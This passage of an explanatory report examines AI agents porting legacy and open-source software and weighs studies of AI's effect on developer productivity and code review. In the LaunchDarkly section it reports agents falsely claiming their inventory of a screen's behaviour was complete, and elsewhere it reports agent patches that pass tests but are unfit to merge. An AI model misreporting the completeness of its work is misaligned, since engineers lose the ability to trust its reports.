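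The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites. But it could not replace GCC. It relied on GCC to compile code for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its own tools for the last steps of building a program were still unreliable, and it could not compile some projects. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

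The programs the new compiler produced were also slow. Even with all its optimisations on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. In Schardl's matrix example, turning on the compiler's optimisations made the program 3.3 times faster, so a similar program would probably run at least 3.3 times slower if it were moved from GCC with optimisations on to the new compiler. The compiler test suites that Carlini mentions mainly check whether programs work correctly, and the agents did much better at correctness than at speed.

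Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. In the passage Willison quotes, he calls it a "competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong undergraduate team might build. He also expects translation between programming languages to become work that AI normally does.

The compiler cost about 20 cents per line, and the Bun port cost about the same, based on the 780,000 lines of Rust that Bun had in July. But only the Bun port could replace existing software. This is probably partly because the compiler's agents had no original to copy, but Bun's agents also used a newer model and had closer supervision.

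### A library that had to match a different original

SafeRE is a Java library for regular expressions, the text patterns that Luu's engine also searches for. Many such libraries take extremely long on certain patterns, which attackers can exploit to overload a server. SafeRE guarantees that the time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Aftandilian recalls in *SafeRE* that when he worked on Java at Google, his team considered building a library like this but decided that it wasn't worth the estimated two engineer-years or so. He has now built one in his spare time, with agents writing all the code.

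The project started as a port of RE2, an existing library with the same guarantee. Aftandilian then changed the goal to letting Java programmers replace Java's standard library with SafeRE without changing their programs. But RE2 and Java's library sometimes behave differently. For example, RE2 reads a certain piece of text as "any lower-case letter", while Java's library accepts the same text but interprets it differently. A faithful copy of RE2 would therefore give Java users wrong answers without any error message.

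He spent most of his time finding such differences. He first used the test suites from RE2 and its Java version, then put SafeRE into six large Java projects and ran their tests. Later he had a program generate patterns systematically and compare SafeRE's results with those of Java's library. These comparisons cover about 20 billion cases, take days to run, and find bugs that ordinary tests would miss. He could do this because a regular expression library is easy to test in isolation. It takes a pattern and a text, always returns the same result for the same input, and needs no database or network.

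Even so, Aftandilian says he won't know whether SafeRE is good enough for production until someone deploys it. The two engineer-years were also an estimate for a library Google could have used, so he has not yet shown that agents did the same job in his spare time.

### When the original keeps changing

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and a large share of the world's networked software uses it. *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, a post from November 2026 by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, discusses two rewrites of curl in Rust by people outside the project. The first, urlx, had appeared a few months earlier. The makers of the second claim to have spent $8,600. By Stenberg's count, their agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks.

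He was not very impressed. He writes that the models had trained on curl's code for years, and that the project has excellent documentation and thousands of tests. In his view, writing the code once was never the hard part. While the agents were working, the curl project merged more than 300 commits, including just over 200 bug fixes that neither rewrite has. In another month there would be about 200 more, and someone would have to keep the rewrites up to date.

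Bun avoided this problem because the team that ported it also owned the original. It could stop developing the Zig version and move its users to the Rust one. People who copy someone else's program can't make its developers stop. (Two groups of programmers who wanted to keep Bun in Zig now face the same difficulty. According to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*, one of them aims to pass all the new tests that Bun's team writes for the Rust version.)

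Faster porting leaves the copy less out of date when it is finished. curl gets about 11 commits a day, so a rewrite that took a year by hand would end up about 4,000 commits behind, while the agents' port was only about 300 behind. After that, speed matters less than whether someone keeps porting curl's new commits.

Stenberg himself mentions the obvious reply that the copiers could translate each new commit as it arrives. The model would probably not cost much. The second rewrite cost about 5 cents per line of C, so if a typical commit changes 50 lines, translating each day's 11 commits would cost about $25 at the same rate. Small changes probably cost more per line, because the agent has to read the code around them, but even at ten times the price the bill would be less than $100,000 a year. Someone would also have to check the results, answer users, and decide what to do when the two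 programs no longer matched. Neither rewrite's makers seem to have said publicly who will do this.

The delay is a particular problem for security, the usual reason for moving to Rust. Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026. A faithful copy could inherit many of the other 67. Each time curl publishes a fix for one, attackers learn where to look in any copy that hasn't applied it.

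Demand for a Rust version may also be weak. In an HN Showcase post from before Stenberg's article, the maker of urlx cited curl's history of memory bugs as a reason to replace it. But the maker also noted that curl's developers had spent four years on an optional Rust component and dropped it in 2024, because no users were asking for it and hardly any developers were interested.

The company that owns the payroll system has an advantage over the people who copied curl because it controls the program. It can hold back most changes for a few weeks while agents port the code, unless a new tax rule arrives in the meantime. But it is much less likely to have 1.39 million checks that work in any language.

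## Why old systems without tests are harder to rewrite

The payroll system is typical of what people usually call legacy software. Governments and banks still run programs in COBOL, a business language from 1959, and the older ones may have no automated tests.

The best official figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its July 2025 report, *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, found that 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion that fiscal year, or 79% of their IT budgets, on running and maintaining existing IT. That includes newer systems, and nobody knows how much goes to old ones because agencies don't have to report it. Some agencies have no standard definition of a legacy system. The Department of Defense counts a system as legacy when it is due to retire within three years,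 so its 60-year-old system on GAO's list, which has no modernisation plan, may not qualify.

Claims about the total amount of COBOL in the world, often hundreds of billions of lines, are even less trustworthy. They are hard to trace to an actual count, and if the US government doesn't know the extent of its own legacy IT, a worldwide total is unlikely to be reliable. *IRONPROOF* (2026) cites a 2017 Reuters figure of $3 trillion in daily commerce through COBOL systems, but that figure doesn't measure how much COBOL exists.

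GAO asked each agency for the three systems that most needed modernising, and ranked the 69 it received. The worst 11 are between 23 and 60 years old, and seven of them have known security vulnerabilities. The two at the Treasury, aged 51 and 59, use COBOL and assembly language (a readable form of machine instructions), and few people still have the skills to maintain them. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems that GAO had singled out in 2019.

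### What an agent needs to know

To replace a program, someone first has to know what it does. The manual, if there is one, describes what somebody intended when it was written. After decades of changes, only the running program shows everything it does, including its mistakes. Bun's agents were also copying a running program, but they had 60,000 tests that showed when they had copied it wrongly.

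People and other programs also come to depend on behaviour that nobody documented or even intended. A clerk may check new employees' bank details by looking at the end of the payroll report, where they are always listed. If a new version sorts everyone by name, it disrupts her routine even though no written rule specified the order.

Much of what an old system has to do isn't written in its source code. COBOL programs often exchange files in which each item has a fixed position, so lengthening the name field by two characters shifts everything after it. A payroll program may also have to finish by two in the morning, when another program collects its output for the bank, and an agent that reads only the payroll code could easily overlook that deadline.

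The owner then has to switch to the new system without interrupting the work. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system. GAO reports that the department abandoned the first three attempts over poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth attempt replaces the old system with a commercial product. It had reached five medical centres by April 2023, when the department paused it because it was not meeting the expectations of veterans and clinicians. Nearly two years later, users at those sites were still generally dissatisfied. Cheaper code might have reduced the costs and delays, but it probably would not have satisfied clinicians who disliked the product.

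### A bug that another program relies on

Even fixing a bug can be a mistake. In COBOL, for example, programmers declare how many digits a field holds. If a result has more decimal places than the field, COBOL cuts off the extra digits unless the programmer has asked for rounding.

Suppose the payroll program stores the overtime rate with two decimal places. A worker who earns $17.35 an hour gets one and a half times that for overtime, which is $26.025. The program stores $26.02, so it pays $260.20 for ten hours of overtime instead of the correct $260.25.

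A faithful port keeps the bug and underpays the worker by five cents. A clean redesign calculates the full amount before rounding and gets $260.25. But suppose the company's accounting program, written years ago to match the payroll system, recalculates each payslip the old way and rejects the whole file if any amount differs. It would reject the redesigned system's file before it reached the bank, and nobody would get paid.

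A port can also fix the bug by accident. *IRONPROOF* notes that most other languages have no direct counterpart to COBOL's data declarations. Ordinary numbers in Python don't drop digits after the second decimal place, so a line-by-line translation that ignored the field's declaration would also produce $260.25. The accounting program would reject the translation, even though it would look like the original.

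When an accounting program relies on a bug in the payroll code, the safest approach is to keep the bug in the rewrite, then fix it in a separate change that also updates the accounting program. This works only if someone notices the bug, and an agent that has only the payroll code can't tell what else relies on it.

### Recovering behaviour from a running system

Agents can start by reading the old code and listing what it does. Two engineers at the software company LaunchDarkly tried this with Claude Code on a screen they wanted to rewrite. In LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026), one of them recalls that the agents would say they had found everything, but found more each time he asked them to check again.

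Engineers can check their understanding of the old code by running it on real inputs, saving the outputs, and requiring the new program to reproduce them. These recordings are called characterisation tests because they capture what the program does, whether or not it is correct. A recording would catch the overtime bug if it included someone whose overtime rate had a third decimal place. But recordings from January to March would contain no year-end tax calculations.

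The owner can also run both systems in parallel on live data, using only the old system's results until someone has explained the differences. A monthly payroll would need a year of this to cover every scheduled event, however quickly agents wrote the code. Replaying last year's inputs is much faster, if the company kept them along with the state of the database at the time.

For some of the code, a proof can replace testing. *IRONPROOF* describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules, then uses a solver to look for an input on which the two versions would give different results. The solver either proves that no such input exists or returns an example, in which case a language model can try to repair the translation. This could catch the overtime bug without a recording. However, the proof compares the Python with the researchers' own representation of the COBOL, so an error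 in that representation could go unnoticed. The proof also covers only business logic, not the two o'clock deadline.

In *AgentModernize* (2026), agents write a specification from the old code, generate tests from it, and compare traces (step-by-step records) of the old and new programs as they run. The comparison is important because an agent that misreads a rule could put the same mistake into both the specification and the tests.

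### How accurate the translations are

Most research on COBOL translation uses programs far smaller than those the Treasury runs. The 322 programs in *SEDCoT* (2026) have a median length of 32 lines, and the longest has 210. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), which also used short exercises, models trained specially for COBOL produced Java that compiled for 98% of the benchmark programs but passed the tests for only 81% to 84%.

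In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) used longer programs, averaging about 1,200 lines. Depending on the model and set-up, 96% to 97% of the Python programs' outputs matched the originals, and 87% to 94% of attempts passed every test. These are good results, but a payroll system that got 96% of payslips right would be unusable. The programs also come from a standard suite for checking COBOL compilers, so each is self-contained and has known correct answers, which an old system without tests lacks. One of the researchers works for Astrio, the company that publishes the experiment's code.

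The closest test to the payroll problem used a shopping mall management system that has been in service for over twenty years. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code port 12 of the system's features to C#. The agent ported each feature in one session, without human feedback, in about five minutes on average. Alves, who maintains the old system, had counted 331 business rules and database operations in those features. He looked for each rule in the new code, then ran both versions and compared what they wrote to the database.

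The new code matched 70% of the rules and operations. Based on the study's percentages, about 69 of the roughly 99 failures were in the two most complex features. One calculates water and energy consumption, and the other handles purchase requests. Mistakes in these features are expensive because the first determines what shops pay and the second determines who has to approve a purchase.

Google found a similar pattern when it moved AI models from TensorFlow, its older framework for building them, to JAX. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) scored the new code for six YouTube models against checklists of everything it should contain. The table compares the two studies.

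| Complexity of the original | Shopping-mall system: rules and operations preserved | YouTube models: checklist items present |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 82% and 95% |
| Medium | 81% | 75% and 90% |
| High | 47% | 59% and 65% |

Agents can do better with help than either column shows. The agent in the shopping-mall study never got a list of its mistakes. A second attempt with that list would probably recover many of the missing rules, just as repeated feedback helped PerfAgent. People can also correct the agents' work. At Google, an expert needed about 2 hours to review and fix the agents' version of one model, which had taken about 16 hours to migrate by hand. For a larger model, review and fixes took 5 hours, compared with 32 hours by hand.

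But the checklists measured whether the code was complete, not whether it was correct. Nikolov and colleagues considered running the old and new models on the same inputs, but found that setting up such tests could be as hard as the migration itself. Many of the models were not yet in use, so subtle errors may still turn up.

Commercial tools are even harder to judge. *AgentModernize* reports that vendors of established industry tools publish no figures on whether the translated system behaves like the original. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM evaluates its COBOL-to-Java tool by combining automatic checkers with language models that act as judges. This lets IBM find weaknesses across many translations, but a vendor's assessment of its own product is poor evidence that a bank could switch off its old system.

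### Google's migrations, with tests in place

Google has saved a lot of time on migrations where regression tests already existed. The best-documented one concerns ID numbers in its advertising business, whose codebase has more than 500 million lines. Programmers had stored many of the numbers in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out. Moving to 64 bits is hard partly because the numbers appear in tens of thousands of places. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a line that reads the first bit of a number by shifting it 31 places. After the change, the line has to shift the number 63 places, but the old version still compiles.

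Developers had once taken about two years to migrate a single type of number by hand. With a tool that found the code that likely needed changing and had a language model edit it, three developers migrated 39 types in twelve months. The model made 69% of the edits, measured in characters, and the developers estimated that the tool had halved the time they spent. Nobody tracked their hours, and the three had given feedback during the tool's development, so their estimate is rough and may be biased in the tool's favour.

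Automating 69% of the edits would plausibly save less than 69% of the time, because people still had to find unclear cases, check the changes and release them carefully. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that in most cases someone had to undo at least some of the model's changes. In another project, the model helped to update 5,359 test files in three months, and Google limited the number of changes per week so that reviewers could keep up. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones presumably need less correction, but reviewers have not sped up in the same way.

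Google also finished some complex migrations that had been stalled for years, so the hours saved are only part of the benefit, as with Bun.

### LaunchDarkly's 66,000 lines

LaunchDarkly's rewrite is a similar case. The screen where customers choose who sees a feature had grown to about 66,000 lines of code over more than a decade. Engineers were spending weeks on changes that should have taken an hour, and one team gave up on changing a menu. Two of the company's most experienced engineers set out to rewrite the screen in six weeks, with a budget of $10,000 for the model. They allowed no new features, and customers were not supposed to notice any difference.

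The company had spent about a year preparing the code for agents, adding faster checks and a tool that detects unintended changes in how a page looks. Agents then wrote most of the first 36,000 lines in less than two weeks, but at the end of week six the rewrite was still far from finished. The engineers had tried to build a largely autonomous system for the rewrite. They made better progress after they went back to working on one feature at a time and guiding the agents themselves. The plan grew from 22 phases to 34 as they discovered behaviour they had missed.

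In *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026), a talk from week eight of the project, Davis says that the company's own staff were using the new version and that he was still finding small things the agents had left out. The company's written account from August still lists the release to customers as the next step. The model had cost about $7,000. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, two engineers cost $80,000 over eight weeks, so a free model would have cut the project's total cost by less than a tenth.

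The company wrote this account of its own project, and it credits much of the rewrite's safety to feature flags, which it sells. The account is still fairly convincing because it includes the missed deadline and the agents' false reports of completeness. Other success stories provide less evidence. Warner (2026), in *Production > Prototype*, claims that two engineers at NRC Health replaced an 18-year-old survey platform in 90 days and saved $500,000 in payments to a vendor. In Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, an analyst who long advised against big rewrites now thinks agents are changing the rules, after speaking to Cloudflare executives about their own project. Companies rarely give talks about rewrites they abandoned, but GAO also reports on failures.

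### Old debt in a new language

Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in a program's design cause later. A faithful port carries most of it over. In 2016, GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* described the Social Security Administration's system for determining retirement benefits as 162 subsystems in COBOL. One effort to modernise it was having cost and schedule problems because the old software was so complex. Agents could translate all 162 into Java, which would make it easier for the agency to hire programmers, but any confusing dependencies between the subsystems would remain. The few people who understood the COBOL might also no longer understand the system.

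Translating C into Rust raises the same problem, with security at stake. The US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme called TRACTOR to automate this work, and DARPA (2024) said the difficulty had always been rewriting old code on a large enough scale. Dan Wallach, who ran the programme, told Hurley (2024) that organisations can't afford enough people to do it by hand. A literal translation would be easiest to automate, but C code often handles memory in ways that Rust allows only in unsafe blocks, where the compiler can't check it. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* therefore aims for the "same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce".

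Code of that quality would remove some of the debt, but it is harder to check because it no longer matches the original line by line. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the programme's tools, which should make the results more reliable than a vendor's. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes work at Intel on testing whether the C and Rust versions behave alike. The paper states that memory errors account for up to 70% of serious security vulnerabilities, but the share varies a lot between programs. For curl, Stenberg estimated that they accounted for 14 out of 81 vulnerabilities of all severities.

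A rewrite can improve the design without changing what users see. LaunchDarkly's new version has about 39,000 lines, down from 66,000, so the rewrite was more than a translation. The payroll owner could port the system first and then have agents improve it in small steps, using the recordings from the old program as tests. This works only if the agents' repeated changes don't make the code worse and the owner keeps paying for improvements once the port is running.

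## Whether more code becomes more working software

Once the payroll port is running, the company will want changes, such as a new tax rule or a faster year-end report. An engineer or an agent writes the code, someone accepts the change, the company releases a new version with it, and people use that version. Researchers have measured AI's effect at each of these stages. Their results range from a slowdown to a seventeenfold increase, and the largest increases are in the amount of code.

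### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known measurement, now mostly of historical interest, is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making any changes that reviewers asked for, so the trial covered the work up to acceptance.

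The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. When they could use it, tasks took 19% longer, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues think it could have helped a lot in small new projects or unfamiliar code. The sample was small, with sixteen developers, and they reported their own times. One of them recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, holding back tasks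 that seemed especially important or daunting, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

That became a much bigger problem in the follow-up, which METR started in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, but neither result is clearly different from zero. METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. AI probably helps most with the missing people and tasks, so METR thinks it was speeding these developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much. In May, METR (2026)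 turned to a survey that asks separately about speed and the value of the work.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 helps explain the slowdown. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects on its own, and its code passed the human author's tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none fit to merge as written. Four of the 15 had passed the human author's tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

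METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of these patches, while the original developers had taken 78 minutes to do a task from scratch. By these figures, starting from the agent's draft would make an engineer almost twice as fast, yet the trial found a slowdown on similar tasks. The estimates probably leave out much of the work, because METR's reviewers could compare each patch with the finished human version. A developer with only the agent's draft first has to find out what is wrong with it.

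METR's later study (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed automatic tests. It was unclear whether the gap between the pass rate and the rate at which maintainers would merge patches was closing. The pass rate rose faster, by about 10 percentage points a year, but this difference shrinks and stops being statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

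### A company that doubled its changes

By 2026, at least one company was merging far more code than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

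AI probably caused only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a 46% increase. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

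Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change did not rise. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, less than one day of work from an engineer who costs $1,000 a day. But this company had many new codebases and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

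### What a share of the code can tell us

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Google has put the figure at 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. These shares don't measure how much more code the companies produce. If engineers write as much as before and AI adds four times that amount, AI's share is 80% and the total is five times as large. But AI's share can also be 80% if it only writes code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves, in which case the total stays the same.

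At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. If people had kept writing as many as before, the number of pull requests per developer would have risen tenfold, but it only about doubled.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller gain with earlier tools. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to the public work of about 160,000 developers. It classified 29% of new functions in the US as AI-written. If people had still written as many functions themselves as before, the AI-written ones would have raised output by 41%. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that output rose by 3.6%. Padding can also inflate AI's share of code when companies measure it in lines, because if an agent uses 30 lines where an engineer would use 10, all 30 count.

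### From code to releases and users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers through several stages of production. They matched developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The table shows the effects of three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take on a task and return a finished pull request.

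| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
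| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects measured in different groups of developers, so nobody observed one group whose commits rose by 180%. The commit figures also average each developer's percentage gain, which overstates the growth in total commits because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, the quarter of developers who had made 0.4 commits a week made 217% more, while the quarter who had made about 21 a week made 62% more. Weighting each group's gain by its output gives a rise in total commits of about 70%, rather than 109%.

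To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines material from the stage before with human effort. If A times as much material arrives and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by this factor, with the values that they fitted to the autocomplete results:

growth = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete made developers change 3.28 times as many lines. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Even with an unlimited supply of code, it would predict only 1.59 times as many files. In this model, AI-written code can't replace the human work at the next stage, so adding more code soon stops helping. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it assumes that the same two values hold at every stage.

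The number of releases or projects may also understate the gain. A project that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year, even if each contains twice as many improvements. A developer who gets twice as much done on the same project still counts as working on one project.

Usage has risen even less than releases. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser roughly doubled. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly not reaching users. That seems right for most of them, but the number of new apps that find at least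 a small audience may still have grown. At 40,000 apps a month, the 21% with ten or more ratings would be 8,400 apps, while 14% of 100,000 would be 14,000.

Downloads are also a poor measure of many improvements in software. People have limited time for new apps, however good, and a program that becomes ten times faster may have the same users as before. App stores leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as payroll systems.

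### How a slowdown and a doubling can both be right

The METR trial and the study by He and colleagues differ in the tools, the code and what the researchers counted. The trial ended in June 2025, the same month the company set its target. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among the first people to adopt Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They found no such rise in the gains from autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study period. This suggests that better models explain much of the difference, although He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of practice.

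The age of the code also seems to matter. At the company, adopting AI increased output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is not clearly different from zero. The projects in METR's trial were also old, at ten years on average. Newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age itself may not be the cause. Still, these results give little reason to expect output to double in an old codebase.

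Finally, METR fixed the tasks in advance and measured the time they took, whereas the other researchers counted what developers produced. Suppose an engineer has three important tasks and five minor ones that she would normally skip. If AI does the minor ones while the important ones take as long as before, her pull requests rise from three to eight, but a trial limited to the important tasks would find no speedup. By He and colleagues' classification, though, which relies partly on titles, the company's new features and bug fixes grew faster than its routine maintenance, so its extra pull requests were not mainly trivial.

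### What happens when agents keep extending their own code

None of these studies followed the code for long enough to show whether it becomes harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 36 programming problems, each with three to eight steps. In one, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for other languages, more complex patterns and automatic fixes. At each step the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but it has no memory of writing that code and never sees the tests.

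The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

A function's weight is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines, and each "if" usually adds one path. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. If an agent adds a new feature with five branches and 21 lines to the large function, erosion rises to 0.58. If it writes a separate function instead,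 erosion falls to 0.47. Both versions can pass the same tests, but the first gives the next person who changes the large function more to understand.

The table shows some of the results. A step counts as fully correct only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier steps.

| Model | Steps fully correct | Correct on the new step's tests | Correct on the core tests | Average erosion | Average verbosity |
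|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

No agent completed a whole problem without an error. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%, and the average cost per step more than doubled from the first step to the last. Asking for clean code at the start made the first version up to a third less verbose, but the code then got worse at the same rate.

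The low scores partly reflect strict marking, since one early mistake can fail every later step, and newer models may do better. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. Orlanski and colleagues found agents' code to be 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source projects, but they based many of the 137 patterns on agents' habits. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem, and agents' code was twice as bad by that measure. The two latest GPT models did much better than the others, so the decline doesn't seem unavoidable. But Opus 4.7 had higher erosion than Opus 4.5 even though it did better on the core tests, so better models won't necessarily write code that is easier to maintain.

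### Whether review is the bottleneck

If agents write code this quickly and it needs this much checking, human review may be the bottleneck. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes, after adjusting for size.

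But the company still doubled its output, because people reviewed a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Since the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold. Human reviewers still wrote comments on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before. Careful human review was scarce, but it stopped limiting output once the company was willing to merge code without it.

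Something similar seems to be happening in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with AI. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific users. For the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, although many small projects may have no other reviewer.

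AI review could remove much of the bottleneck if it works. Suppose a payroll change takes six hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour of human time, the total falls from 8 hours to 2.5, which is 3.2 times faster. If AI review also lets people skip three reviews out of four, the average total falls to one hour, which is 8 times faster. In the Bun port, AI reviewers caught at least one serious memory bug that the compiler had accepted.

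There is little evidence that companies can safely skip those reviews. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and when Qi and colleagues tested merged speedups, they found many changes in behaviour that no existing test covered. Experienced engineers could check this better by reviewing a random sample of the changes that only AI had approved, or by planting known bugs and counting how many the AI reviewers find.

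Automated tests can replace more human checking in a port than in new development, because a port's results can be compared with the old program's. When payroll software has to handle a new tax rule, for example, there are no old payslips to check the results against.

Even if AI reviewed code perfectly, someone would still have to decide what is worth building, when to release it and how to get people to use it. Agents may take over some of this work too. Demirer and colleagues' model, fitted to data on autocomplete, predicts far fewer pull requests than developers actually produced with agents, probably because agents help at several stages instead of only producing more code at the first. If that continues, the gap between code written and software released should narrow, though more releases won't by themselves bring more users.

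## How much AI systems would gain from better code

An AI company can benefit from speeding up its own training code without finding new users for it. If the code runs twice as fast, the company gets twice as much training from the same chips. Speeding up the code that runs a finished model for customers helps in the same way. The size of the gain depends on how much faster this code could become if someone rewrote it as well as possible, with the same methods and hardware.

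The Python that AI developers write mostly calls kernels to do the heavy computation, and specialists have already tuned the most important kernels. The 60,000-fold speedup of Leiserson and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how much AI systems would gain. Large training runs are often already about as close to the hardware's limit as Schardl's finished program, which reached 42% of that limit. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup is also a poor guide, since it came from test code that trains a small model.

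### The utilisation bound

A chip's utilisation, u, is the share of its peak arithmetic that does useful work. For a language model, it is:

u = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (peak operations per second)

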